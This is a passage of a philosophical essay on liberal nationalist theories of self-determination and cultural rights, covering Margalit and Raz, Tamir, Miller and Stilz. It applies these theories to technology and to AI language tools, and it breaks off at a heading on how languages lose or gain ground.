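Fiction readers fail several of these tests. Reading novels does not bring with it a cuisine or a way of raising children. Anyone who reads fiction is a fiction reader, whatever other readers think, and in most places people don't know whether their doctor is one. In some countries, though, talking about the latest novel marks a person as one of the intelligentsia. In some societies, the football club a man supports is among the first things his neighbours know about him, but supporting it doesn't teach him a trade or how to behave at a funeral.

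Margalit and Raz's later argument relies most on the fifth feature. They observe that being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not. People cannot lose such an identity by doing badly, so it gives them a kind of security that a career does not. Outsiders can join the group, but only by slowly taking on its culture.

An encompassing group need not have the full set of institutions that makes up Kymlicka's societal culture. The Sámi easily qualify, though they could hardly run a whole modern economy in their own languages. Some religious groups, some racial groups and social classes also qualify, and a person can belong to several at once. Margalit and Raz admit that social classes have no right to self-determination. The six features therefore identify groups whose condition matters to their members, but a further criterion is needed to decide which of these groups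 may claim political power. The features are also vague. They come in degrees and were never meant as a legal definition, which is reasonable in an explanation, but anyone who wants to turn them into a rule would have to make them much more precise.

### How a group's fortunes reach its members

Margalit and Raz argue that what happens to a group affects its members in two ways. First, when a culture decays or a state persecutes it, its members have fewer and less attractive pursuits open to them, and less chance of succeeding at them. Second, people's sense of who they are depends partly on the groups they belong to, so contempt for the group can damage their self-respect.

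The argument from options draws on the account of personal autonomy in Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An autonomous person is partly the author of their own life, which requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz illustrates a lack of adequate options with a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices there. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that nobody need have pushed him, since bad luck alone can deprive a person of autonomy. Under Raz's test, options are adequate if they allow people, throughout their lives, to exercise all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, and also to leave any of these undeveloped. These include drives to move about, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and the affections, and occupy the mind.

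A culture turns these drives into things a person can do. Raz's 1994 essay *Multiculturalism* illustrates this with chess. To play, a child has to accept that rooks do not move diagonally. Chess could not exist without such rules, even though they look like restrictions. The options that matter most in life, such as being a doctor, a parent or a friend, also depend on rules, but these are too many and too subtle to write down in full. People learn them by growing up among others who already follow them. Someone can invent a new game, but not everything in their life, because most of what people do has to be automatic.

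Kymlicka stresses that culture gives options their meaning, and Raz shows that it also holds the know-how people need to take them up. A culture can therefore decay even while full descriptions of it survive. For example, a library may contain an excellent account of how a fishing village baptised its children and settled its quarrels, but nobody could learn to live that way by reading it.

Wall thinks Raz's test of adequate options is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish give their members ways to move, feel, imagine and think, yet Wall thinks their community does not support autonomy. The test also leaves out what particular people have already built, such as a life organised around a family farm. Raz accepts, much as De Schutter does, that people cannot easily replace projects they have long been committed to. But an interest in keeping an option does not by itself oblige anyone to supply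 it, and Wall argues that keeping the farm going may burden other people too much.

Raz also holds that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) finds this too strong. Applied to groups, Raz's view implies that a culture deserves protection because it makes worthwhile lives possible. Margalit and Raz say that the case for protection weakens, and may disappear, if the culture depends on exploiting people or persecuting other groups. Kymlicka reaches similar conclusions by asking whether members are free to question their customs. Raz's approach requires someone to judge whether the customs are good, which is harder to do without prejudice.

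In the 1994 essay, Raz also argues that membership matters because parents and children need a common culture to understand each other and stay close. A policy that forcibly separates children from their parents' culture therefore harms families, even if the children end up with more options.

Margalit and Halbertal later objected to Kymlicka that another culture might supply the options just as well. The argument from options is open to this objection, but the argument from self-respect largely avoids it. A Welsh speaker who learns perfect English gains a second set of options, but this does not stop her neighbours from sneering at the Welsh. She cannot easily escape by ceasing to be Welsh, because other people will go on seeing her as Welsh whatever she decides. Raz adds that a slight to a person's culture is particularly offensive when it has the authority of the state or the majority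 culture behind it.

Both arguments are about individuals, whose interests can differ from their group's. A moon landing may raise the world's opinion of the United States, which is in the country's interest, without necessarily making any American better off. Margalit and Raz conclude that even a large decline in a group's fortunes may matter little to its members. A people therefore can't establish a claim just by showing that its prestige has fallen. Margalit and Raz also say that, other things being equal, a larger group's fortunes count for more because they affect more people. Raz later qualifies this for public money, arguing that small groups able to sustain themselves should get more per head, because libraries, museums and similar institutions have high overheads however few people use them.

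### Self-government as a means

None of this shows that a group should govern itself. One way to reach that conclusion is to argue that self-government is valuable in itself, and Margalit and Raz examine the most promising version of that argument they can find. In this version, membership of an encompassing group is an important part of who a person is, and people need to express it fully to live well. That means expressing it openly in the life of the community. Politics is an essential part of that life, so the group needs a political life of its own.

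Margalit and Raz accept the first part of this argument, that people need to take part openly in their group's culture and should not have to live in a society where ridicule of it is normal. But they argue that people can express their membership in public without doing so in politics, for example through a social club or the local arts. Political involvement is normally optional, although a moral crisis such as the rise of Nazism in Weimar Germany can give everyone a duty to take part. People who want to fight for their group politically can do so in a state they share with other groups, so the need for expression gives no reason to draw the state's borders around one people.

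This argument is convincing about what individuals need to express, but it may not answer everyone who values self-government for its own sake. A Scottish member of parliament who argues for Scotland at Westminster expresses her identity well enough, but she is not taking part in Scottish self-government, which is what some people value. Margalit and Raz considered only one argument for the intrinsic value of self-government, though they thought it the most promising. Tamir gives the political expression of identity much more weight than they do.

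Margalit and Raz themselves defend self-government as a means to a group's prosperity and self-respect. Controlling its own affairs may make these easier for a group to secure, or may be the only way to secure them. Whether either is true depends on history. Persecution is the usual evidence, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A majority can also harm a minority through ignorance or indifference, and these attitudes may be too settled for anyone to realistically expect change. A persecuted group, meanwhile, may have other ways to fight back, and independence may bring economic decline or disorder that leaves its members worse off. The interests of outsiders also count, as do those of members whom the group would oppress.

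### Who is to decide?

The case for self-government is about which outcome would be best, whereas a right to self-determination settles what Margalit and Raz put as "who is to decide?" If a people with that right votes for independence when it would have done better to stay, its decision is still binding. If the right protected only correct decisions, the real choice would belong to whoever had the authority to say which decisions were correct.

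A vote cannot settle who holds the right to self-determination, because someone must first decide who may vote. In a dispute over Scottish independence, the result may depend on whether only the Scots vote or everyone in Britain does. Margalit and Raz also reject the principle that, because political union rests on consent, any part of a state may leave when it likes. They argue that the groups that matter most to people are ones they did not choose to join, and that the principle does not determine what counts as a part. They ask, for example, whether everybody whose surname begins with "g" and ends with "e" would have a veto.

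Margalit and Raz let the encompassing group decide on its own independence because its members are best placed to judge whether it can flourish without it, and because groups under other people's rule often suffer persecution, contempt or neglect. They admit that this makes the group a judge in its own cause, and that an impartial tribunal would be a "far superior solution". They leave the decision to the group partly because they knew of no international machinery that could reliably enforce a tribunal's rulings and expected none in the near future.

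The right has conditions.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The group is a substantial majority in the territory | Independence should not create a minority problem as large as the one it solves |
| An overwhelming majority wants a state, and the wish is deep and lasting | A group can leave on its own decision but can rejoin only if the other side agrees |
| The group acts to secure its prosperity and self-respect | A rich province should not leave merely to keep its wealth |
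| The new state is likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights | Independence should do good and not add a new oppressor |
| Somebody takes steps to prevent grave damage to other countries | Outsiders have interests too, which free-trade agreements, port facilities or demilitarised zones can protect |

Margalit and Raz's example of the wrong reason to claim self-determination is Katanga, the mining province that tried to break away from the Congo in the 1960s. Katanga could not claim it in order to keep its uranium to itself.

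Under the territorial condition, a group that is not a majority anywhere, like the Roma in most of Europe, has no right to self-determination, however badly others treat it. Those in power ought to consider the group's interests, but the group does not get to decide. Margalit and Raz defend the condition partly by arguing that the things that matter most to the quality of life, and that politics can still protect, are local, such as customs and physical surroundings. They grant that economic life was already no longer local in 1990.

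A majority that obtains a state does not come to own it. Writing in 1994 about cultures that live side by side without separate territories, Raz says that a multicultural state consists of diverse communities and belongs to none of them. Raz, who was born in Haifa, published a stern critique in 2000 of an Israeli judgment upholding the declaration that Israel is a "Jewish and democratic state" (Finnis 2025, *Joseph Raz*).

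### Does self-respect need a respected group?

Margalit and Raz first claim that how much others esteem a group *affects* its members' self-respect. They then conclude that self-respect *requires* general respect for the group. They offer no evidence for either claim. They call the first perhaps a "brute fact" and the whole argument common sense, which they expect readers to qualify in the usual ways.

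The weaker claim is plausible but the stronger one is doubtful. Members of despised peoples often get a firm sense of their own worth from one another, their religion or their work. Colonised peoples who demanded independence plainly thought they deserved better, and they would hardly have made the demand if contempt had destroyed their self-respect.

A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. Margalit and Raz say that an encompassing group gives its members "effortless secure belonging". For people who keep their self-respect despite contempt, belonging is no longer effortless. A Danish speaker in a country where people mock Danish can keep her self-respect, but she has to work at it, and her English-speaking neighbour does not. Kymlicka's Aboriginal bidders face the same kind of unfairness.

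In an Oxford thesis, *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, Metcalfe (2000) questions whether the group matters in the way this argument assumes. Metcalfe distinguishes membership, how others see a person, from identity, how people see themselves. The two often conflict, because a person can belong to a cultural group without taking its culture seriously. Metcalfe concludes that people's interests in identity are fairly weak and that supporters of cultural rights exaggerate them.

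The distinction is useful because it separates two kinds of victim. If strangers in the street abuse an atheist from a Muslim family, they harm her even though she does not identify with Islam. But a law against harassment would protect her as an individual, and she might not want Muslims as a body to have any power on her behalf. Margalit and Raz's argument applies to people who both identify with the group and suffer from others' contempt for it. There are many such people, but counting a group's members won't show how many.

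The respect people are supposed to need is also compatible with ordinary disapproval. Raz compares loving one's culture to loving one's children, which does not require parents to think their children are geniuses. A people can therefore tolerate outsiders finding its poetry dull. Raz even thinks some hostility between neighbouring ways of life is unavoidable, since people who value patient thought and people who value quick action will tend to look down on each other. If ordinary disapproval were the harm, every culture in a mixed society would have a claim against all the others. The harm has to be something worse, and the 1990 essay lists ridicule, hatred, discrimination and persecution.

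### Feelings that rest on a mistake

Margalit and Raz give people's feelings a good deal of authority. They say that what matters, to a considerable extent, is whether people feel at home where they live and whether they feel respected or humiliated. A group that wrongly believes others are persecuting it may suffer many of the ills of real persecution. The mistake is relevant because it suggests a different cure, correcting the belief. If nobody can correct it, the feeling still counts, up to a point. They treat predictions differently, because an independent observer may be a better judge of whether persecution is likely than the people who fear it.

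People who wrongly believe they have been humiliated are still hurt, but it is less clear that their hurt gives anyone else a duty. If it did, a politician could create such a duty by persuading people that their neighbours despised them, and the more easily offended of two peoples would tend to get its way. Opposite decisions may also offend different groups, as in the dispute over what to call the Sea of Japan, where any single name may offend someone. Adding up the hurt feelings seems a poor way to settle the matter, because it would favour the larger population.

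Margalit and Raz discount some feelings. They accept that the English may have an interest in belonging to Great Britain, but say that it should not stand in the way of Scottish independence if the other conditions hold. Raz also expects majorities to stop thinking of the state as their own, which many of their members would surely feel as a loss. It seems sensible to treat felt disrespect as evidence of a harm, but to require further evidence before burdening other people with a remedy. That evidence might be contempt that an outsider could also recognise, or neglect that has lasted for years after members complained.

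### When something else would work

If self-government is only a means to an end, a group seems to lose its case for it once something else serves that end equally well. Scotland has its own parliament, courts and schools. If these already keep Scottish life flourishing and respected, the case for independence is weak on Margalit and Raz's view. The Scots could still have the right to decide, because that right allows a people to judge wrongly.

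The right is less secure than this suggests, however, because the group must be trying to secure what is necessary for its prosperity and self-respect. Scots who sincerely but mistakenly thought independence necessary would meet this condition. Scots who knew it was unnecessary and wanted the revenue from North Sea oil would fail it, like Katanga. Scots who wanted to govern themselves, without expecting to be any more prosperous or respected, would seem to fail it too. Many people will think this is wrong. An adult does not have to prove that a guardian is doing a bad job before taking charge of her own affairs, and they would say the same of a people.

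Margalit and Raz want international bodies to check whether a group meets the conditions, though they have just said that none is reliable enough to decide the whole case. The two positions are compatible, because it is easier to show that a new state is driving out its minorities than that a culture would have withered without independence. But anyone would find it hard to establish the motives of several million voters.

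If a trustworthy tribunal were created, the group would lose its right to decide, along with some of its reasons for wanting independence. This follows from treating the right as a means, which also makes the strength of a group's claim depend on who else is available to judge. A people may have a strong claim to decide whether it needs a state, because no impartial judge of that question exists, but a weak claim to decide whether a particular firm has discriminated against its members, because an ordinary court can judge that.

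### From states to technologies

Margalit and Raz deliberately set aside claims similar to a complaint about a foreign technology company. Governments, mostly in poorer countries, were invoking self-determination against multinational companies and the World Bank. They say their conclusions bear on such claims but do not settle them, because the essay does not examine what a sovereign state is entitled to. The right they defend is a right to decide on independence, held mainly against the state that rules a territory, and Denmark is already independent.

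The broader value of self-government includes a group's power to shape its own social and economic environment on any matter that is properly one for political decision. This could cover a law about software. But on liberal theories of limited government, some matters are beyond the reach of politics, and what people read and say in private is an obvious candidate.

A technology would matter under the argument from options only if it made a culture's practices decay. Raz's account suggests looking at how people pass these practices on. If children came to learn mainly from foreign videos how to cook, court and mourn, the local ways might disappear even though nobody had banned them. But Raz sees nothing wrong in one culture's gradual absorption into another if nobody coerces its members and it does not result from a lack of respect for them. He also suspects that people who announce the death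 of their culture are often just resisting change. So the evidence would have to show that the change was too fast for people to adapt to, or that the young were abandoning their parents' ways because others had taught them to be ashamed of those ways.

The argument from self-respect would apply to a technology only if it made contempt for the group part of the public culture in which its members live. If nearly everyone in a country watched the same television network, and its dramas always cast the people of one region as thieves and fools, the network would meet this condition. The same dramas on one channel out of two hundred would meet it much less clearly. Insults from a foreign company would normally carry less weight than insults from the state or the majority, because the company does not speak for either. But a ministry or school that adopts the company's product lends that product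 some of its own authority.

A technology can also do harm when nobody involved feels contempt. Suppose a popular phone's keyboard lacks several letters of a minority's alphabet because nobody at the manufacturer knew about them. On Margalit and Raz's view, ignorance and indifference can be reasons for self-government, but the case is strongest when they are too entrenched to change. Here, writing to the manufacturer once might be enough to get the keyboard fixed.

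The remedies Raz proposed in 1994 mostly require other people to accommodate a group, and give the group little power over those people. He wanted the law, public bodies and "private companies and organizations that serve the public" to recognise each group's customs, and he wanted television to make room for every group. By this standard, the phone's maker should add the missing letters. If it refused for years, and no rival sold a phone with them, the speakers would have a better case for asking their government to require the letters.

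## Tamir and Miller: national identity and a shared public culture

Margalit and Raz treat self-government as a means to prosperity and respect, so a people that has both without governing itself has little reason to claim self-government. Tamir thinks such a people could still lack a public life in which its members recognise their own culture. Miller thinks it could lack control of the culture through which citizens come to trust one another and work out what they owe each other. Both therefore think that even a prosperous, respected people can have reason to look after its common culture.

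### A person who chooses and belongs

Tamir's *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) combines the liberal idea that people can examine and change their lives with the nationalist idea that they do so as members of communities that have already shaped them. In the book's second chapter, translated into Hungarian as *Nemzeti identitásválasztás és a kultúrához való jog*, she argues from these ideas that individuals have a right to a culture. She uses Raz's definition, under which a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty.

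Tamir argues that the right to culture protects people's choices, because although they are born into a culture, as adults they can stay, leave or join another. She disagrees with Kymlicka, who had argued that membership of a culture deserves protection because nobody chooses it. One of her examples is Simcha Goldman, an observant Jewish captain in the US Air Force, whose superiors would not let him wear a kippah on duty at a military hospital. Goldman's claim depends on his current commitments, whoever his ancestors were, so it would have been no weaker if he had only recently converted to Judaism. Nobody could have made him wear a kippah if he had given up the religion.

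Tamir treats culture as a choice, so she has to explain why other people should do more for it than for a taste in cars. Kymlicka's view avoids this difficulty. She answers that some choices make people who they are. Employers give staff time off to vote but not to visit a car show. A canteen with Muslim or Jewish staff should serve something besides pork, but it need not cook Japanese food for a worker who happens to like it. For hard cases she relies largely on a society's shared sense of how much eccentricity it can tolerate, which is likely to favour familiar religions over new ones. Her better answer is that members of a minority did not choose to be a minority, even if they chose their culture, which brings back part of Kymlicka's point about unchosen disadvantage.

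Tamir gives the right to a culture to individuals because it includes a right to remake that culture. If the group held the right, its leaders would decide what the culture was. Her example is a Canadian Indian community that lets a man who marries an outsider stay but excludes a woman who does the same. She says Kymlicka was prepared to accept this in 1989. If the right is the woman's own, she can demand that the community accept her marriage, or join others to found an alternative one. Tamir also rejects the idea that each culture has one authentic version. When Kenya's elite took up the golf and riding of the British settlers, an English officer remarked that these had become national institutions. Tamir treats such mixtures as new cultures, with as good a claim as old ones.

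To show how an individual can have a right to something people do together, Tamir imagines a Miss X, the only member of her culture in country Y. Miss X can sing in her own language and read her culture's books on her own, as a musician without an orchestra can play solo. If the state spends money on culture, she is entitled to an equal share per person. If a few families join her, fifty flags for their festival will still cost more apiece than ten thousand would. The state can top up their budget but cannot make them a majority. Tamir concludes that members of minorities may feel culturally oppressed even in a just society, and may long for a place where most people share their culture.

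### A public sphere, with or without a state

Tamir thinks national self-determination is about this longing. *Либеральный национализм* (Tamir, 1995), a Russian translation of a later part of the book, distinguishes it from democratic self-rule. People have self-rule if they can take an equal part in political decisions, even when they lose a vote. National self-determination also depends on the outcome, because a nation has it only if its public life expresses something distinctive about that nation.

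A people can therefore have self-rule without national self-determination, or the reverse. A single European state could give every citizen a vote and still leave Danes or Greeks without national self-determination. A dictatorship can deny its people self-rule while its schools, courts and ceremonies fully reflect their culture. Tamir quotes Isaiah Berlin's observation that people sometimes prefer bad government by their own kind to decent government by outsiders who do not recognise them as equals. She adds that Québécois and Aboriginal Australians have full civil rights but feel pushed aside, because the institutions that govern them are based on someone else's culture.

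Her argument has six steps, which in short are these.

1. Membership of a nation shapes how people see themselves, so their well-being depends partly on how the nation fares.
2. Individuals therefore have a right to keep their national identity.
3. To keep it, they must be able to express it in public as well as in private.
4. This requires a public sphere that members share.
5. Some political institutions there should reflect the nation's language, history and culture, so that members can regard them as their own.
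6. A state would allow this most fully, but each nation's claim has to leave room for the equal claims of others.

There is not enough territory for every nation to have a state, so most have to accept a federation, regional autonomy or institutions of their own within a larger state. Tamir admits that luck affects how much autonomy a nation can have. A nation alone on a large island can have more autonomy than one in a crowded valley, but she does not think this wrongs the nation in the valley.

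Step 5 is the most disputable. Margalit and Raz agree that people need to express their culture in public, but argue that clubs and the arts may be enough. Tamir can reply that a state always has some culture of its own, so people whose culture it leaves out notice this whenever they deal with an official. That is a good reason to change how the official behaves. It may also be a reason to give the nation power over the official's department, depending on whether the existing state would make the change if asked.

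Another risk is defining self-determination in a way that a dictatorship could satisfy. Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, avoids this with a "moderate" version that requires institutions to be democratic or broadly inclusive, and some of them to have boundaries that let a national group decide its own affairs. An authoritarian government therefore cannot justify itself by appealing to tradition.

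### A right, or only an interest?

People have many important interests that give them no right to a particular institution. Lee, in *The Identity Argument for National Self-Determination*, accepts that national identity matters and needs some institutional protection, but denies that this establishes a right to a state. To reach that conclusion, nationalists must assume that an important interest gives people a right to the *best* protection for it, which Lee calls the Optimal Protection Principle. Religion is a counterexample. Faith matters enormously to believers, and a religious state might protect it best, yet few liberals think that Methodists have even a provisional right to one.

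Lee adds that a state controls much besides culture. It decides where to build bridges and where to put the financial district, and these decisions affect people outside the nation. An interest in culture can support authority only over cultural affairs. Lee therefore defends a right to a shared public forum in which members can speak together and run their cultural affairs. Tamir could accept most of this, since she does not think every nation needs a state. Lee even quotes her as saying that the language of rights should not prescribe particular political arrangements.

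But even a forum places burdens on others, and Raz's definition of a right requires an interest strong enough to put others under a duty. Patten offers the most convincing way to meet that requirement, by applying the principle of even-handedness to self-government. A state that gives one national group a parliament it can identify with, and gives another group none, treats the second unequally. Before devolution, people in England who felt British governed themselves through Westminster, while people who felt Scottish had no parliament of their own. The Scottish Parliament reduced that inequality. Leaving some powers at Westminster is also fair to people in Scotland who feel British, so Patten does not think the argument favours independence.

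On Patten's account, an interest in national identity becomes a right when public institutions already serve other people's identities, and the duty falls on those institutions. A foreign company that sells a product in Scotland has not distributed self-government unequally, so his argument does not apply to it directly. His argument could apply to a government that bought a service for one national group and neglected another.

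### Miller's public culture

Miller's *On Nationality* (1995) defends versions of three beliefs that he finds in all nationalists. In a 1993 version, which The American Interest reports, the first belief is that nationality can be part of personal identity. Someone who answers "Who are you?" with "I am Swedish" is not saying anything "irrelevant or bizarre". The second is that people have special duties to fellow nationals, which is why he calls nations "ethical communities". The third is that nations have a claim to self-determination.

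The book describes a nation as a community held together by its members' belief that they belong together. It has a history and a homeland, acts collectively, and has its own public culture. Miller defines a public culture as a set of shared understandings about how the members are to conduct their life together. These can include political principles, such as a belief in democracy, and social norms, such as filling in tax returns honestly or queueing for the bus. The public culture may also include a language or a religion. Food, dress and taste in music normally belong to private culture, which can vary within the nation.

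The public culture also specifies what members owe one another. If a people believes everyone should get medical care according to need, its members owe each other care on that basis. Another people might reasonably recognize different obligations.

But the line between public and private can shift. Tudor's *Why Every Nation Should Nurture (a Thick and Inclusive) Nationalism* discusses a quarrel over "tortellini of hospitality" at a festival in Bologna, intended to let people of other faiths join in. Some politicians presented the protests against the dish as a defence of national tradition. What someone cooks at home is private on Miller's account, but a festival dish can become a symbol of who belongs. Whether something is part of the public culture therefore depends on how people treat it, and politicians can make almost anything a public matter by drawing enough attention to it.

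Miller takes seriously the worry that a public culture makes some citizens feel second-class, but he rejects the popular remedy of defining the nation purely by political values such as free speech and the rule of law. He argues that these values hardly differ between liberal countries, so they cannot explain why people feel attached to their own. Religious conservatives may also find a liberal creed harder to accept than a looser cultural identity. He prefers to keep the culture and let everyone argue about it on equal terms. The majority decides yes-or-no questions, but it should accommodate minorities where it can. At a coronation, for example, a cleric of the established church would lead the service, and other faiths could take part around it.

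The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that even a mild state religion implies that citizens who do not share it are not full members. Miller compares state support for a religion to a government favouring ice hockey because it is the national game. Badminton players might grumble, but they could not say that their citizenship had lost its value. He concedes that religions, unlike sports, make claims about truth. He also cites a 2017 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that state support for one religion did not lower religious minorities' confidence in public institutions. He admits that confidence in parliament is only a rough measure of whether people feel they belong, but the result counts against Nussbaum's general claim.

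Miller's argument still has a weakness in how it assigns the burden of proof. A minority that wants to change a national symbol must show, "with evidence and not merely by assertion", that the symbol prevents full inclusion, while a majority that wants to keep it need only value it. If the majority's feelings of attachment count, it is hard to see why the minority's feelings of exclusion should need further proof. It would be fairer to ask for evidence from both sides or from neither.

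### Trust and redistribution

Miller's best-known argument for a public culture is that it supports the trust that welfare states and democracies need. In a welfare state, people pay now for strangers they will never meet, and they are more willing to do so if they believe that the strangers are not cheating and would do the same for them. People in a country of fifty million can't know who is trustworthy the way villagers can, so they need some other ground for confidence, and Miller thinks a shared national identity provides it. In a democracy, the losers of an election also have to trust the winners not to abuse their power.

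Miller argues that liberalism needs nationality, but he notes a milder version of this thesis, in which a shared identity only helps democratic institutions work. The milder version is much easier to believe and is enough to justify some spending on a public culture.

Surveys that compare national feeling with trust cannot settle whether one causes the other, since good public services may themselves make people proud of their country. *Nationalism and Ethnic-Based Trust* (2016), by the political scientist Amanda Lea Robinson, offers better evidence from an experiment near a national border in Malawi. Robinson measured how strongly participants identified with the nation, reminded some of them of their nationality, and observed through their behavior whom they trusted. Shared nationality increased trust about as much as shared ethnicity did. Participants who identified strongly with the nation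 trusted members of their own and other ethnic groups equally. Those who identified weakly trusted their own group more, unless they had been reminded of their nationality.

The experiment supports one step in Miller's argument, that national identity can help people trust each other across ethnic lines. The effect of the reminder suggests that the identity itself produces some of this trust. But the experiment did not test whether people would pay higher taxes, or whether they needed a common culture as well as a common country.

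The content of the identity seems to matter too. Tudor argues that an inclusive national story, with a place for every caste and religion, was the main reason India became a stable democracy when its neighbours did not. In her account, Narendra Modi's government has since put Hinduism at the centre of that story, and violence against minorities has risen. A national identity that leaves out Muslims may increase trust among Hindus while destroying it between Hindus and Muslims. Miller's argument therefore supports an identity that nearly all citizens can share, but not a government's promotion of a narrower one.

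Tamir shares the concern with solidarity. According to a Publishers Weekly review of her 1993 book *Liberal Nationalism*, she believes the modern welfare state needs communal feeling. In *Why Nationalism* (2019), she argues that educated and mobile people can now look for work and schooling almost anywhere, while others depend on what their own state provides. Those who stay behind can reasonably want leaders who put fellow citizens first, and Tamir hopes that national feeling can renew the bargain between the classes. In an essay that Tudor discusses, she also traces a "revolt of the majority" in Western countries to economic insecurity combined with a loss of cultural privilege.

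The economic part of this is a complaint about justice, since a state may really have neglected its poorer citizens. People used to seeing only their own culture in public may also resent losing that privilege when they have to share the space, but their resentment does not show that anyone has wronged them. It may still be a reason to make the change tactfully.

### When a market erodes what its customers value

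Miller's work offers a way to think about cases like the Danish shopkeepers and their English software, which Kymlicka's theory had trouble with. Lee reports Miller's point in *On Nationality* that maintaining a national culture involves a coordination problem, so the culture can decay even though nobody intends it to. In his later chapter, Miller compares a country's inherited character, its old buildings and landscapes, to a public good, which a state may have to provide because everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

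To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a home-made television service costs each household €10 a month and an equally entertaining foreign one costs €4. Each household would also be willing to pay €8 a month to live in a country that makes its own news, comedy and drama, however much of it the household watches. A household that switches saves €6, and its one subscription makes no difference to whether the home service survives. So every household switches, and the home service closes. Each household has saved €6 but lost something it valued at €8. A compulsory licence fee would have left them all better off.

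The argument is attractive because it relies on what the customers themselves want, not on a claim that home-made drama is better or that people have bad taste. But it depends on the figures. If households valued the home service at only €5 beyond the pleasure of watching it, closing it would be no mistake, and the fee would make them pay for something they did not want enough. Asking people whether they care about their culture is a poor way to find out how much they value the service, because they can say yes without paying anything. A vote on an actual tax is better evidence.

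Some people will have to pay for the service even though they place no value on it. Miller replies that only a strict libertarian would forbid the state to act until every citizen agreed, and that a fair state will also spend something on minority cultures. This is reasonable for modest sums, such as the taxes most people pay towards museums they will never visit.

The argument supports the fee but not a ban on the foreign service. A defender of a ban might say that a common culture requires people to watch the same things, and a subsidised drama nobody watches gives them nothing to talk about. But if people can easily get the home-made drama and still prefer the foreign one, the market is probably not frustrating their wishes.

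### Did elites invent the nation?

All these arguments assume that there is a national culture to protect, but many historians describe national cultures as fairly recent products of states. Ernest Gellner argued that industrial societies needed workers who could read and move about, so they built school systems that taught everyone one language and one history. If officials made up the culture, it seems strange for officials today to defend it as the people's heritage.

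Daniel (2025), in *Liberal Nationalism and the Objectivity of National Culture*, discusses Gerson and Rubin's objection that liberal nationalists admit nations are imagined, yet give language and history special weight as though these were objective facts. Gerson and Rubin add that a national culture has to stay partly "opaque", because it would lose its hold on people if they examined it openly. This is awkward for Miller, who wants everyone to be able to debate the national culture.

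Daniel replies first that showing where a belief came from does not prove it false. The claim that nations are purely modern is also mistaken. English common law was part of English identity long before the British state existed, and Owain Glyndŵr's revolt of 1400 to 1415 aimed to restore an independent Wales under its native laws.

Daniel's main reply uses linguistic relativity, the modern form of Herder's idea that a language shapes its speakers' thoughts. Malagasy speakers describe the past as in front of them and the future as behind them. Some experiments suggest that a noun's grammatical gender affects how people classify the object it names. Daniel also cites the linguist Daniel Everett's work on the Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no number words and who, on this account, cannot think in numbers. Because a language stores its speakers' history and people think in it, language,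 history and culture belong together and are all part of who a person is. A national culture would then be objective in a way that a football club's culture is not.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than this. Everett later took part in tests which found that Pirahã speakers could match quantities exactly while they could see the objects, but made mistakes when they had to rely on memory. Number words seem to help people keep track of quantities, which is a weaker effect than making the thought possible. The effects of grammatical gender also fall far short of a national outlook. And different nations can share a language, as Australians and Americans do. Daniel answers that each country has made English its own, and accepts that language matters less to Australian identity than to Welsh identity. That seems right, but it means the argument works well for Wales and rather badly for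 Australia.

The argument has a more serious problem with people who do not care about their language. Daniel says that they may be wrong about what is central to their identity. Perhaps they are, but a liberal state could do little about it. Tamir's right to culture rests on what individuals choose to identify with, and it would lose its purpose if a linguist could overrule them.

Tamir simply accepts the charge that nations are invented. All nations edit their past. President Sukarno spoke sincerely of Indonesia's 350 years as a colony, although the idea of Indonesia dates from the twentieth century and the Dutch took most of the territory between about 1850 and 1910. Tamir adds that nation-builders cannot make up just anything, because people have to recognise themselves in the result. Israelis and Palestinians built their cultures recently but are no less attached to them. If a culture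 matters because of its place in people's lives, its age doesn't matter. It still matters who does the inventing, because a government with sole control of the national story can exclude its critics from it.

### Self-determination without a cultural premise

Anna Stilz thinks liberals can avoid this quarrel. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she rejects the view that political boundaries should follow cultural ones, because a government that favours one culture tells its other citizens that they have less of a stake in the state. She asks instead why colonial rule was wrong, and looks for an answer that would also explain why self-determination is valuable.

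Bad government and the lack of a vote cannot fully explain what is wrong with colonial rule. A colonial power that respected basic rights would still have wronged the people it ruled. Stilz imagines that France had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya and given every Libyan the full rights of a French citizen. Libyans could then vote but would still have a complaint. Something like this happened in Ireland, which elected members to the British parliament from 1801 and still wanted independence.

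Stilz argues that in all these cases people could not regard the institutions over them as their own work. Citizens are "takers", who benefit from a state's protection, and "makers", who keep the state going by obeying its laws, paying taxes and voting. They have an interest in doing this willingly, as part of a shared project. A tourist in Brazil needs a working legal system but would not mind if Argentina supplied it, whereas most Brazilians would mind a great deal. To satisfy citizens' interest in cooperating willingly, the state must protect basic rights, including the freedom to form and express opinions, and most citizens must actually affirm their political cooperation, without being frightened or indoctrinated into it.

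A persistently alienated group has a claim to different boundaries or more autonomy, whether or not it has a distinctive culture. But Stilz says that if the group is otherwise fairly treated, it can ask others to bear only moderate costs, and must weigh its interest against theirs. Alienation can also end. American planters overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but 93% of voters later chose statehood, and she takes this to have superseded the case for restoring independence. But the ballot did not offer independence, and by then many of the voters were settlers or their descendants. The result may depend on who counts as the people, a question about groups that Stilz hoped to answer without appealing to culture.

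Stilz's account also needs a way to tell which alienation deserves a response. White settlers who could not accept majority rule in Africa were sincerely alienated too. She can say that they had no reasonable objection to a state that protected everyone's rights, but then whether alienation deserves a response depends largely on the reasons behind it. These reasons will often be cultural, as when a state runs its courts in a language that part of the population barely understands. People in that position claim that they are shut out, and culture explains why they feel that way.

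Stilz's view is still a useful alternative for readers who doubt that cultures have clear boundaries. Tamir would ask whether a public service reflects the nation's language and traditions, while Stilz would ask whether citizens can see it as something they run together. Her question does not arise for a private product that people are free to ignore. It would arise if a welfare office let a foreign company's AI system decide claims, even if the system wrote the national language perfectly.

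## AI that translates, speaks and writes a people's language

Many AI systems handle smaller languages badly, and liberal nationalists have more to say about that than Stilz does. Liberal nationalists all treat language as a main carrier of a people's culture, so if AI changes which languages people can live their lives in, their theories apply more firmly to this use of AI than to any other.

### How a language could lose or gain ground

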